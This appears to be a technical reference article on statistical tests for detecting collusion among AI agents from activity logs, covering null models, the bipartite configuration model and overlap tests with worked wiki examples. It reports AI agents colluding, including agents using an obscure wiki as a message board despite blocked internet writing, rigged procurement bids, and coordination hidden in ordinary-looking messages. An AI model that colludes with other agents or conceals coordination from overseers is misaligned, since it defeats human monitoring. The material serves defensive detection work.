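# Statistical tests for detecting collusion among many interacting AI agents

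## What a test for collusion has to decide

Statistical tests for collusion among AI agents are methods for judging, from records of what many agents did, whether some of them worked together in a way that nobody in charge had allowed. An agent here means an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as posting, bidding or editing. Thousands of agents now share websites, markets and software tools, and the operators often have little evidence except their logs. Most of the methods come from older research on traders, banks and social media accounts. They compare the logged behaviour with what one would expect if nobody were colluding.

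Suppose that over a month, a thousand agents each edit twenty of the two thousand pages on a wiki, a website whose visitors can edit its pages. Each line of the wiki's log gives an agent's name, a page, a time and the new text. Most pairs of agents have no pages in common, but a dozen or so pairs have four. The defender, meaning whoever is responsible for the wiki, wants to know whether those pairs are colluding. Logs like this exist. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, documents how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a little-visited German wiki as a message board in mid-2026, and *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) counted 13,692 edits by 3,102 agents on 4,027 pages.

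### Five explanations for the same pattern

Social scientists have an older version of this problem. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from the question parents ask about jumping off a bridge because a friend did, and list six reasons why both friends might jump. One may have inspired the other. They may have become friends because both like thrills. Or the bridge may be falling down. For two agents that keep meeting on the same wiki pages, five explanations cover most of the ground:

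1. Both agents are busy, or the pages are popular, and they met by accident (chance).
2. Something outside the pair sent both to the same place, such as the same underlying model, the same task or the same schedule (a common cause).
3. One agent saw what the other had done and followed it (imitation).
4. The agents work together as their operators intend, one writing, say, and the other checking (permitted cooperation).
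5. The agents work together for an advantage that those responsible for the system did not intend or allow (collusion).

Coordination is any dependence between agents' actions that arises because they take account of each other, whether or not this is permitted. It includes imitation, permitted cooperation and collusion, but not correlations due to chance or common causes. A coalition is the set of agents that collude.

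Two agents can behave alike by chance, and this is more likely when both are very active. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) shows this with social media accounts in a dataset on a Cuban information operation (a covert campaign to sway opinion). Two pairs of accounts each had a similarity score near 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, for their hashtag use. The paper compared them with simulated accounts that were just as active but drew hashtags at random. Fewer than 1% of simulated pairs matched the less active pair's score, but more than 90% matched the more active pair's. In the same simulations, the typical similarity of two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 at five hundred. A fixed similarity threshold would therefore mostly pick out very active accounts.

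Common causes are a worse problem with AI agents than with people, since many agents may be copies of one model. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) say the fundamental challenge of monitoring is telling coordination from correlation, and they point to shared training data and similar architectures as sources of false signals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two decisions can only become correlated if information reaches the systems that make them, but this information may come from a message between the agents or from a common source. Researchers who study human accounts have met the same problem. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, cite work by Pantè and colleagues in which the evidence earlier studies had suggested for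 coordination between states disappeared once ordinary accounts were included for comparison.

Imitation and common causes are also hard to tell apart. Suppose agents tend to follow other agents that have similar tasks, and the log does not record anyone's task. If B follows A, then A's edit yesterday is a clue to both agents' tasks. It therefore helps predict what B edits today, even if B copied nothing. Shalizi and Thomas show that no amount of passive observation removes this ambiguity without strong assumptions, and that assuming simple linear relationships is not enough. A defender who logs the task each agent received is in a much better position than one who logs only edits, but the methods for separating common causes from collusion, described later, require more than task logs.

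Collusion may involve the same behaviour as permitted cooperation and differ only in breaking the rules. Collusion.wiki's investigators used the word "collude" because the agents gained an advantage on their tasks in a way their developers did not intend. They pointed out that the developers had blocked writing to the internet, which nobody could have worked out from the pattern of edits. Collusion does not require intent or communication. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because intent is hard to ascribe to something like a basic trading program. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to hold prices above the competitive level without exchanging any messages.

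### Hypotheses, p-values and two kinds of error

A test begins with a null hypothesis, which on the wiki could be that two agents chose their pages without regard to each other. The alternative hypothesis is that they had an arrangement. To calculate anything, the defender has to turn the null hypothesis into a null model, which is a probability model of how the traces (the logged behaviour the defender can see) would look without collusion.

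Suppose two agents each edit three pages of a ten-page wiki. Under the simplest null model, each agent picks its pages at random. Of the second agent's 120 possible choices, one matches all three of the first agent's pages and 21 match exactly two. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the log shows a complete match, the p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. If the agents shared only two pages, it is (21 + 1)/120, or about 0.18.

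The defender also needs a cut-off, and should fix it before looking at the data. Flagging only complete matches gives a false-positive rate (the share of innocent cases that a test flags) of 0.8 per cent. Suppose the two agents are colluding and have agreed on two pages as meeting points, and each picks its third page at random from the other eight. They will match completely only one time in eight, so the strict rule has a power (the probability that a test flags a real case) of 12.5 per cent. Flagging any pair that shares two or more pages would catch these agents every time, but it would also flag 18 per cent of innocent pairs.

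A longer log eases that trade-off but doesn't correct a wrong null model. Suppose one of the ten pages is a front page that every agent edits on arrival, so each agent chooses only two pages from the other nine. The p-values are then too small. Two innocent agents match completely one time in 36, which more than triples the strict rule's false-positive rate, to 2.8 per cent. Under the looser rule, the rate is 42 per cent.

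Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn about this general problem in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A p-value tests every assumption in the model at once, so a very small one does not show which assumption failed. It may be that the agents acted independently, that all pages were equally attractive, or that the analyst did not try twenty analyses and report the best. A p-value of 0.008 does not mean there is a 0.8 per cent chance that the agents are innocent, because the calculation assumes they are. A large p-value does not show that they are innocent either, since the strict rule misses the partners with two agreed pages seven times in eight.

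So a test that rejects chance has ruled out only one of the five explanations, and only the version of chance in its null model. A defender can build known innocent causes into that model, such as busy agents, popular pages or daily rhythms, and whatever is still surprising afterwards deserves more attention. Iannucci and colleagues treat a group as evidence of coordination only if such expected patterns cannot account for its whole signal. Even then, the coordination may not be collusion. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, designed their method to find accounts that act together, whether their purpose is malicious or benign, and recommend that a person review the groups it returns. It seems right to use any of these tests this way, to produce a shortlist for review. Showing collusion also requires evidence about what the agents gained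 and what the rules allowed.

### Why checking agents one at a time fails

Examining each agent separately and removing the bad ones can miss collusion, because a member of a coalition may do nothing wrong by itself. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a procurement platform on which competing firms' agents submit bids. If some of the agents agree on who wins each round and at what price, every bid still looks defensible, and no agent breaks a rule that applies to it alone. The same problem has occurred with accounts run by people. Changing one's username on Twitter was ordinary behaviour, but Pacheco and colleagues found 23 accounts that took the same username within five days in March 2017. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that agents that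 are safe individually can make up an unsafe system.

The defender must therefore look at pairs and groups. A population of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for a thousand agents. In the thousand-agent wiki, if every agent picks its twenty pages at random from the two thousand, a given pair has about a 1 in 31,000 chance of sharing four or more. About sixteen of the 499,500 pairs should then do so by luck, so the dozen or so suspicious pairs may be coincidences. The 3,102 agents on the German wiki form 4.8 million pairs. There are far more groups than pairs, and a thousand agents contain more than eight trillion possible groups of five.

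### What the defender can see

A test has to decide all of this from traces of the agents' actions, messages, tool calls (requests to outside software) and timing. Idowu and colleagues propose that platforms record the messages between agents with their times and routing, actions such as bids and prices, and every read or write to shared memory. A platform that controls its own infrastructure can do this, but it usually cannot look inside agents that other organisations run. In Ghanem's procurement case, the platform has no access to the suppliers' model weights, internal activations or private prompts, and may see only some of the agents' traffic.

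When agents are missing from the log, the defender loses an even larger share of the pairs. A defender who sees a random half of the population sees both members of only about a quarter of the pairs. The names in the log are also unreliable. Idowu and colleagues note that anyone can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, so one agent may appear under several names.

Complete logs would still leave out the agents' reasons. Collusion.wiki's investigators could read what the agents posted but not the reasoning the models generated beforehand, which stayed inside OpenAI. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents can hide coordination in ordinary-looking exchanges so well that a defender who reads every message cannot detect it. That is a worst case, and the agents on the German wiki posted their messages openly. Still, it means that a test that finds no collusion can never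 certify that a population is free of it.

### From the log to a network

To test anything, the defender first has to give the log a shape. The simplest is a table with a row for each agent and a column for each page, holding a 1 where the agent edited the page at least once and a 0 where it did not. A small one looks like this:

| | Front page | Page A | Page B | Page C | Page D | Agent's total |
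|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Page's total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

The table also describes a bipartite network, which has two kinds of node (here, agents and pages) and links only between nodes of different kinds. Each 1 in the table is a link, and each total is a node's degree, meaning its number of links. The columns can also represent things other than pages. Pacheco and colleagues build such networks from images, usernames and shared posts, and in a market the columns could be auctions.

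The overlap of two agents is the number of things both acted on. If *m*(*i*, *a*) is the entry for agent *i* and page *a*, the overlap of agents *i* and *j* is the sum of *m*(*i*, *a*) × *m*(*j*, *a*) over all pages, because the product is 1 only where both agents have a 1. Linking agents by their overlap turns the bipartite network into a network of agents alone, called its projection.

The table omits how often an agent edited a page, which Silva and colleagues keep by replacing the 1s with counts. It also omits the times of the edits, so it can't show who followed whom. Iannucci and colleagues instead use the intervals between two accounts' actions on the same item.

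The small table shows why raw overlap misleads. Agents 1 and 2 share three pages, and so do agents 1 and 4. But agent 4 edited every page on the wiki, so it would have shared three pages with agent 1 whichever three agent 1 had picked, and their overlap carries no information. Popular pages also inflate overlap, because a page with *d* editors adds a shared page to *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs of agents. When Murtuza put eight general pages, including the front page, back into one analysis of the German wiki, the number of pairs of edits to compare rose from 27,162 to 556,513. A usable null model for such a table has to account for how many pages each agent edited and how many agents edited each page.

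## Maximum-entropy networks as a model of chance

The simplest null model for the small wiki uses only the fact that 13 of the 20 cells in its table contain a 1. It gives every agent the same probability, 0.65, of editing each page. Any two agents should then share 5 × 0.65² pages on average, or about 2.1. But agent 3 edited only two pages, so it cannot share that many with anyone. Saracco, Straka and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks*, point out that this uniform model applies the same standard to every pair and therefore mostly links nodes of high degree, which on a wiki are the busy agents. The model is just as wrong about popular pages, since it makes two agents no more likely to meet on the front page than on page D.

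Many probability distributions avoid both errors by keeping the total for each agent and each page at its observed value. One of them gives the observed table a probability of 1, so under it no overlap in the table would be surprising. The defender therefore needs a rule for choosing among these distributions.

### Jaynes's principle

The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed such a rule in 1957. Of all the probability distributions that agree with what one knows, choose the one with the largest Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. For a distribution that gives each possible table *M* the probability *P*(*M*), the entropy is

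*S* = −Σ *P*(*M*) ln *P*(*M*),

where the sum runs over all possible tables. The small wiki has 2²⁰ of them, about a million. The entropy is zero if one table has all the probability and reaches its maximum, 20 ln 2 or about 13.9, if all tables are equally likely. Any constraint, such as a known average, rules out some distributions. Among those that remain, one with less than the maximum entropy would favour some tables for reasons that are not in the data.

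Jaynes had statistical mechanics in mind, where a physicist may know the average energy of a gas but not what each molecule is doing. *Breaking of ensemble equivalence in networks* (Squartini, de Mol and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to networks, with degrees in place of energy. The principle is a rule for inference, not a prediction that innocent agents will behave as randomly as the distribution allows. If they behave less randomly than that, the model is missing a constraint.

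### Deriving the bipartite configuration model

*Randomizing bipartite networks* (Saracco, Di Clemente and colleagues, 2015) applied the principle to world trade, with countries in place of the wiki's agents and exported products in place of its pages. The resulting bipartite configuration model (BiCM) is a maximum-entropy ensemble, the most random probability distribution over networks that keeps chosen features at their observed values on average. In the BiCM, those features are the degrees of all the nodes.

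Write *k*(*i*) for the number of pages agent *i* edited and *d*(*a*) for the number of agents that edited page *a*. The problem is to maximise *S* while the average degree of every agent and every page stays at its observed value. The standard method attaches an unknown number, a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint: α(*i*) for each agent and β(*a*) for each page. Setting the derivative with respect to *P*(*M*) to zero then gives

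ln *P*(*M*) = constant − Σ α(*i*) × (degree of *i* in *M*) − Σ β(*a*) × (degree of *a* in *M*).

A degree is just a count of 1s in a row or column. So each 1 in the cell for agent *i* and page *a* adds −α(*i*) − β(*a*) to the logarithm, which multiplies the probability of the table by *x*(*i*)*y*(*a*), where *x*(*i*) = e^−α(*i*) and *y*(*a*) = e^−β(*a*). A 0 multiplies it by 1. The probability of a table is therefore a product with one factor per cell, and this means that the cells are independent of each other. In each cell the two outcomes have weights *xy* and 1, so the probability of a link is

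*p*(*i*, *a*) = *x*(*i*)*y*(*a*) / (1 + *x*(*i*)*y*(*a*)).

The cells' independence follows from the maximisation, because the degrees contain no information about how one cell depends on another. The product *xy* is the odds of an edit, so an agent with twice the *x* of another has twice the odds of editing any given page.

The values of *x* and *y* come from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed table as probable as possible. The logarithm of that probability is

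Σ *k*(*i*) ln *x*(*i*) + Σ *d*(*a*) ln *y*(*a*) − Σ ln(1 + *x*(*i*)*y*(*a*)),

where the last sum runs over all cells. At its maximum,

*k*(*i*) = Σ *p*(*i*, *a*), summed over pages, for every agent *i*, and
*d*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*i*, *a*), summed over agents, for every page *a*.

The expected degrees equal the observed ones, which gives one equation per node. Solving these equations generally requires a computer.

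*Fast and scalable likelihood maximization for Exponential Random Graph Models* (Vallarano, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) proves that the log-likelihood is concave in the multipliers, so any maximum a search finds is the global one. One of the paper's methods rearranges the first equation as *x*(*i*) = *k*(*i*) / Σ [*y*(*a*) / (1 + *x*(*i*)*y*(*a*))], does the same for *y*(*a*), and feeds the results back into the right-hand sides until they stop changing. It starts from each node's degree divided by the square root of the total number of links. Nodes of the same kind with equal degrees get equal parameters, so they can share one equation. For trade networks of about 1,280 nodes, this cut roughly a thousand equations to a hundred, and every method tested found the solution within hundredths of a second.

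For the small wiki, the fitted probabilities are:

| | Front page | Page A | Page B | Page C | Page D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.137 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Apart from rounding, the rows and columns add up to the totals in the original table. Agent 4 edited everything and every agent edited the front page, so those links are certain, and only agent 4 can have edited page D. As Saracco and colleagues observed in 2016, links that are certain carry no information about similarity, so an analyst can drop nodes like agent 4 and the front page before testing, which removes the overlap between agents 1 and 4.

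### A shortcut for sparse networks

If every *xy* is small, the denominator in the formula for *p* is close to 1, and the equations have a solution that needs no computer:

*p*(*i*, *a*) ≈ *k*(*i*) × *d*(*a*) / *L*,

where *L* is the total number of links. This shortcut, which network scientists call the Chung–Lu approximation, is exact when all agents are equally busy or all pages equally popular. It fails where a very busy agent meets a very popular page. For agent 4 and the front page it gives 5 × 4/13, or 1.54, which is not a probability.

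Some analysts cap such values at 1, but the expected degrees then differ from the observed ones. Vallarano and colleagues show that in networks where a few nodes have far more links than the rest, the product of two large degrees can exceed the total number of links. The shortcut is therefore least reliable for the agents and pages with the most links, which produce most of the innocent overlap.

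### A thousand agents

In a wiki with 1,000 agents and 10,000 pages, where each agent edits 50 pages and all pages are equally popular, there are 50,000 links and each page has five editors. Since all agents have the same number of links, and so do all pages, the BiCM assigns the same probability to every agent-page pair, 50/10,000 or 0.005. The shortcut (50 × 5/50,000) and the uniform model give the same value.

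Suppose next that ten of the pages become popular and half the agents edit each of them. Each agent still edits 50 of the other 9,990 pages, so agents now edit 55 pages on average. The uniform model spreads the 55,000 links evenly, giving each agent a probability of 0.0055 of editing any page. The BiCM gives a probability of 0.5 for the ten popular pages and 0.005 for the rest. Two given agents therefore both edit a particular popular page with probability 0.25, but both edit a particular ordinary page with probability 0.000025. Testing this wiki against a null model that averages over the two kinds of page will produce many false findings of coordination.

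The shortcut still works here because the agents all edit the same number of pages. If one of them edits 500 pages instead of 55, the shortcut gives it a probability of about 4.5 of editing each popular page, while the BiCM gives about 0.91.

### Keeping degrees exactly or on average

The BiCM keeps degrees at their observed values only on average. In any one network drawn from it, an agent that actually edited 50 pages may have 43 or 58. The older alternative keeps every degree exactly. The analyst finds two agents and two pages such that the first agent edited only the first page and the second agent only the second, then swaps the two edits, which leaves every total in the table unchanged. After enough random swaps, the table is a fair draw from all tables with those totals. The analyst records the overlaps and repeats the process.

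Sampling by shuffling is much slower than the BiCM. *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone* (Neal, Domagalski and Sagan, 2021) reports that even the fastest shuffling method can need several seconds for each draw from a large network, and that estimating a very small probability accurately takes a very large number of draws. The BiCM calculated a million link probabilities in about 0.026 seconds on an ordinary processor. The paper also compares nine ways of approximating the link probabilities of the exact ensemble, using 384 sets of degrees small enough that every possible table could be listed. The BiCM and a far slower method that also maximises entropy were equally accurate, and more accurate than the other seven.

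One of their examples, the uncertain part of the small wiki with its 1s and 0s exchanged, shows how the two ensembles differ. Only five tables have exactly the small wiki's totals. Across these tables, the probability that agent 1 edits page A is 0.8, close to the BiCM's 0.784. But agents 1 and 2 share three pages in one of the five tables, or 20 per cent of the time, whereas under the BiCM they share at least three about 47 per cent of the time. Nearly equal link probabilities can therefore give quite different chances of a large overlap, because the BiCM allows both agents to edit more pages than they did.

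It might seem that such fluctuations would average out in a large network. Squartini and colleagues proved that they do not. They measured the gap between the two ensembles by relative entropy, which says how far one probability distribution lies from another, in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the only constraint is the total number of links, the gap per node shrinks to zero as the network grows, and either ensemble will do. If the degree of every node is a constraint, the gap per node does not shrink. For a bipartite network with constraints on the agents' degrees alone, it is the average over agents of

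ln √(2π*k*(1 − *k*/*M*)),

where *M* is now the number of pages. With 50 edits each on 10,000 pages, this comes to 2.87 nats per agent, or about 2,870 nats for a thousand agents. Fixing only the total leaves a gap of about 6.3 nats for the whole wiki. The larger figure has a simple meaning: the average-degree ensemble gives an agent exactly 50 pages only about one time in 18, the logarithm of 18 is about 2.9, and every further agent adds the same amount again. Two later papers extend the result for ordinary networks. *Is breaking of ensemble equivalence monotone in the number of constraints?* (2018) shows that the gap changes steadily in one direction with the number of degrees held fixed, and *Covariance structure behind breaking of ensemble equivalence in random graphs* (2017) finds that in dense networks it grows even faster than the number of nodes.

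The difference matters most for pages that few agents use. A page with five editors has ten pairs of agents that share it. On the thousand-agent wiki, the expected number under the BiCM is 12.5, because the number of editors varies around five and an extra editor adds more pairs than a missing one removes. For a page with a single editor, which no pair can share, the expected number is still about 0.5.

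This effect can be mistaken for a finding. In their 2015 trade study, Saracco and colleagues reported that countries as a whole had fewer exports in common than the BiCM predicted, and concluded that countries tend to avoid direct competition. But the total number of shared exports depends only on how many countries export each product, as a formula in the same paper shows. The exact ensemble would have reproduced that total, whereas the BiCM overestimates it in any network where some links are uncertain, so the shortfall is not evidence about competition.

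The average-degree test is usually too cautious, so it can miss collusion. Neal and colleagues tested both ensembles on a network of 196 cities and the 100 firms with offices in them. Milan and Paris had 26 firms in common. The probability of at least that many was 0.0033 with exact degrees and 0.0275 with average degrees, and the cut-off was 0.025, so only the exact test linked the two cities. Over the whole network, the average-degree test kept about a third as many links. Raising its significance level from 0.05 to 0.12 made the two networks similar, and in simulations where both kinds of degree varied, the best level was about 0.13. Applying that correction to a log of agents seems risky, because the simulated networks had at most 200 nodes on one side and 1,000 on the other, and the best level depended on how the degrees were distributed.

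Neal and colleagues also simulated two hidden groups whose members favoured their own group's items, and both ensembles recovered the groups equally well. The BiCM's loss of power may therefore matter less for large groups than for single pairs. Squartini and colleagues advise choosing between the ensembles on principle instead of convenience. If an operator gives each agent a quota of exactly 50 edits, the exact ensemble describes the situation better. If agents edit as their work requires, an observed count of 50 is partly luck, so it is reasonable to let it vary.

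### Counts and directions

The BiCM ignores how often an agent edits a page. *Inferring comparative advantage via entropy maximization* (2023) describes versions that replace the 1s with weights, either whole numbers, such as edit counts, or continuous quantities, such as money. These versions fix each node's strength, the sum of its weights.

However, a model that fixes only strengths can mislead. Suppose an agent makes 500 edits, ten on each of 50 pages, on a wiki with 10,000 equally popular pages. Under the maximum-entropy model that fixes only the total of 500, the edits would fall on about 476 different pages on average, and the agent's concentration on 50 pages would be extremely unlikely. Vallarano and colleagues leave out models that fix only strengths, because earlier work had found them poor at reconstructing real networks, and use models that account for both degrees and strengths.

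Links can also have a direction. In *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter*, Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues (2019) drew an arrow from each account to the messages it wrote, and from each message to the accounts that retweeted it. Their null model fixes, on average, how many messages each account wrote, how many it retweeted, and how many retweets each message received. If the model fixed only each account's average number of links, regardless of direction, an account that only writes and one that only retweets could look equally active. A wiki's defender could separate creating pages from editing them in the same way.

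### The constraints decide what counts as chance

A feature of the network can look suspicious only if the null model does not hold it fixed. Neal and colleagues show how much this matters by comparing models that fix the degrees on only one side of the network with the model that fixes both sides exactly. They measured how much the resulting networks overlapped using the Jaccard index, which is the number of links two networks share divided by the number found in at least one of them. When a few items were far more popular than the rest, networks from the model that fixed only the agents' degrees had an average index of 0.19 with those from the model that fixed both. When agents differed widely in how busy they were, the index for the model that fixed only the items' degrees was 0.08.

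In their 2016 paper, Saracco and colleagues allow the simpler models if the degrees on the unconstrained side vary little, with a standard deviation below about half the mean. On the thousand-agent wiki with ten popular pages, the standard deviation of page degrees is almost three times the mean, so a defender needs both sets of constraints.

Even the full BiCM assumes that any agent could have edited any page. The probability of an edit should be 0 if the agent lacked permission to edit the page or started running after the page had disappeared. Neal and colleagues leave this kind of constraint to future work, giving the example of an author who was not alive to write a paper. Without this constraint, two agents confined to the same small part of the wiki will seem to seek each other out.

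Shared interests cause the same problem. *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers* (Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi, 2023) compared accounts by the web addresses they shared, which is very close to comparing agents by the pages they edit. Two accounts that follow the same news sources will have more addresses in common than such a model predicts. This suited Pratelli and colleagues because they wanted to find people who followed the same news. A defender looking for collusion would want the null model to account for most of that similarity, and can account for some of it by adding the agents' model family or task as a constraint.

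Whichever ensemble the defender chooses, they fit the model to the same log that may contain the collusion, so a coalition's own edits raise the degrees that define chance. In the wiki where every page has five editors, if twenty more agents agree to meet on one page, that page has 25 editors and its fitted probability rises from 0.005 to about 0.025. Under the model, two agents with ordinary activity are then 25 times as likely to meet there by chance, so their meeting is weaker evidence of collusion. If the coalition included half the population and used ten pages, the fitted probabilities would be about the same as those for the ten innocent popular pages. If every agent joined, the fitted probability for the meeting page would be 1, and the page would no longer count in the test. Link swapping has the same weakness because it preserves the same totals.

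The effect is small for a pair of colluding agents, because two extra editors barely change a page's degree. Against larger coalitions, the defender can fit the model to an earlier period, or to agents known to be independent, and then apply it to the log in question. This keeps the coalition out of the baseline, but any page that has become popular since then, for whatever reason, will look like a meeting place.

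## Testing whether two agents overlap too much

The defender can use the BiCM's link probabilities for every agent and page to calculate how many pages any two agents should share by chance. Saracco and colleagues turned this into a test in their 2016 paper. For each pair of agents, the defender counts the shared pages, computes the probability of an overlap at least that large under the BiCM null model (the p-value), and links the two agents if the p-value is below a cut-off. These links form a validated network.

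### The distribution of the overlap

Cells in the BiCM are independent, so agents *i* and *j* both edit page *a* with probability *q*(*a*) = *p*(*i*, *a*) × *p*(*j*, *a*). Their overlap is a sum of independent yes-or-no variables, one for each page. Pages differ in popularity, so *q*(*a*) varies and the overlap follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which generalizes the binomial to trials with unequal probabilities. Its mean is Σ *q*(*a*), and its variance is Σ *q*(*a*)(1 − *q*(*a*)).

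On the small wiki with four agents, agents 1 and 2 share three pages. For this pair, *q* is 1 for the front page, 0.784² = 0.615 for pages A and B, 0.432² = 0.187 for page C, and 0 for page D, so the expected overlap is 2.4. The pair is certain to share the front page, so they share at least three pages if they share at least two of A, B and C. The probability that they share both A and B is 0.378, and the probability that they share C and just one of the other two is 0.088. The p-value is the sum of these, the same 47 per cent as before, so an overlap of three is not evidence of collusion.

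Listing the possibilities like this is impractical on a large wiki, because 10,000 pages contain about 400 trillion sets of four. Saracco and colleagues instead use an algorithm based on Fourier transforms. A simpler method adds the pages one at a time. After each new page, the probability of *k* shared pages is (1 − *q*) times the old probability of *k*, plus *q* times the old probability of *k* − 1.

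### Four shared pages on two wikis

In the wiki with 1,000 agents and 10,000 equally popular pages, each agent edits 50 pages. Every *q* is therefore 0.005², or 0.000025, and the expected overlap is 0.25 pages. Two agents share no pages with probability 0.78, and four or more with probability 0.00013.

On a second wiki, half the agents edit each of ten popular pages, as before, on top of their 50 ordinary ones. Each popular page has a *q* of 0.25, so the ten together raise the expected overlap by 2.5, to 2.75. The p-value for four shared pages is now about 0.29, which means that more than one innocent pair in four would share at least that many, compared with one in 7,500 on the first wiki. A pair on the second wiki needs ten shared pages to get a p-value below 0.00013. The p-value threshold for significance should depend on the number of pairs.

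The statistic also gives every shared page the same weight, which is a weakness on the second wiki. If two agents share four obscure pages and no popular ones, their overlap is four and the p-value is 0.29. If the defender leaves out the ten popular pages, the p-value is 0.00013 again. It therefore makes sense to run the test without the most popular pages too, as long as the defender decides which ones to drop before looking at any pair.

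### The Poisson approximation

For large datasets, analysts often replace the Poisson-binomial distribution with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events and needs only the mean μ. The probability of *k* shared pages is then e^−μ μ^*k* / *k*!. Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco (2021) used this approximation in *Brexit and Bots* for more than ten million tweets from about a million accounts.

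Le Cam proved that the two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most Σ *q*(*a*)². Barbour and Hall's sharper limit, given in Sason's *Improved Lower Bounds on the Total Variation Distance for the Poisson Approximation* (2013), multiplies that sum by (1 − e^−μ)/μ. On the wiki with equally popular pages, the sharper limit is 0.0000055, which is negligible beside a p-value of 0.00013. With the ten popular pages, it is 0.21, which guarantees very little accuracy.

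The approximation is still good for four shared pages on that second wiki, giving 0.30 instead of the correct 0.29, but for ten shared pages it gives 0.00058 instead of 0.000027. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, trace such failures to the variance. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, here 2.75, but the overlap's variance is only about 2.1. Using the average *q* for every page would not help, since Hoeffding proved that, for a given mean, equal probabilities produce the widest distribution. Both shortcuts overstate the probability of large overlaps, so they reduce the test's power but do not add false alarms.

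The normal distribution, or bell curve, can understate the probability of a chance overlap, making innocent agents look collusive. On the wiki with equally popular pages, it puts the probability of four or more shared pages at about 4 in 100 billion, which is about three million times too low. It is suitable only when the expected overlap is large, and even then it can be inaccurate. In Saracco and colleagues' trade data for 2000, a version corrected for skewness missed about 20 per cent of the significant links.

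### The hypergeometric test

Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2011), in *Statistically Validated Networks in Bipartite Complex Systems*, use a test that requires no fitted model. It assumes that each agent draws its pages at random from all *N* pages. If the agents edit *k*(*i*) and *k*(*j*) pages, they share exactly *X* with probability

C(*k*(*i*), *X*) × C(*N* − *k*(*i*), *k*(*j*) − *X*) / C(*N*, *k*(*j*)),

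where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and it produced the p-value of 1/120 for the two agents who picked the same three pages out of ten.

The test fixes the exact number of pages each agent edits but treats all pages as equally popular. When pages are equally popular, it gives four shared pages a p-value of 0.00011, close to the BiCM's. On the wiki with ten popular pages, where each agent edits 55 pages, the expected overlap under the test is only 0.30 pages, so it gives four shared pages a p-value of 0.00023 when the correct value is 0.29. A cut-off of 0.001 would therefore flag 29 per cent of innocent pairs on that wiki.

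*How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (Catalano and Mantegna, 2026) derives the size of this error for sparse networks. The BiCM's expected overlap is 1 + ρ times the hypergeometric one, where ρ is the variance of the page degrees divided by the square of their mean. ρ is zero when all pages are equally popular and about 8.1 with the ten popular pages, which accounts for the rise from 0.30 to 2.75.

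To fix this, Tumminello and colleagues sort the pages into classes with the same number of editors and test each class separately. This also keeps popular pages from masking obscure ones. However, it requires more tests and splits the evidence among them. Their data on 66 organisms and 4,873 gene families had 64 classes, so each pair of organisms needed 64 tests. If two agents share four pages from four different classes, each test counts only one shared page. Sometimes the classes are also too small to use. In a set of 89,605 films linked by their actors, the number of films per actor ranged from 1 to 247, so Tumminello and colleagues tested the films without classes and warned in their 2010 preprint that some of the links would be false.

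Catalano and Mantegna compared the BiCM and the hypergeometric test, without classes, against a test that preserves every degree exactly. They used three datasets: organisms linked by gene families, countries by exports, and ingredients by recipes. In the table, "extra" links are those that the exact test rejected.

| | Organisms | Countries | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (unevenness of popularity) | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
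| Links found by the exact test | 882 | 672 | 373 |
| BiCM: found / extra | 604 / 0 | 291 / 0 | 228 / 0 |
| Hypergeometric: found / extra | 882 / 1,185 | 672 / 860 | 293 / 0 |
| Hybrid: found / extra | 761 / 0 | 651 / 100 | 291 / 0 |

The BiCM added no links beyond those the exact test found, but it missed between 31 and 57 per cent of that test's links, mainly because its variance was too large. The hypergeometric test did better only where popularity was nearly even. The hybrid combines the BiCM's mean with the hypergeometric variance, which was close to the exact variance in all three datasets, for reasons that Catalano and Mantegna cannot fully explain. The exact test is only a benchmark, and its links may also have innocent causes. Still, the BiCM looks like the safer choice for a defender whose pages vary in popularity and who wants to avoid false accusations.

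Part of the BiCM's caution comes from the surplus of shared pages it expects when each page has few editors, and in sparse networks this has a simple cure. Tian, Lautz and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Complements and Substitutes from Sales Data*, use a formula that removes the surplus:

expected overlap ≈ *k*(*i*) × *k*(*j*) × Σ *d*(*a*)(*d*(*a*) − 1) / *L*².

On the wiki with equally popular pages, this lowers the expected overlap from 0.25 to 0.20 and the p-value for four shared pages from 0.00013 to about 0.00006.

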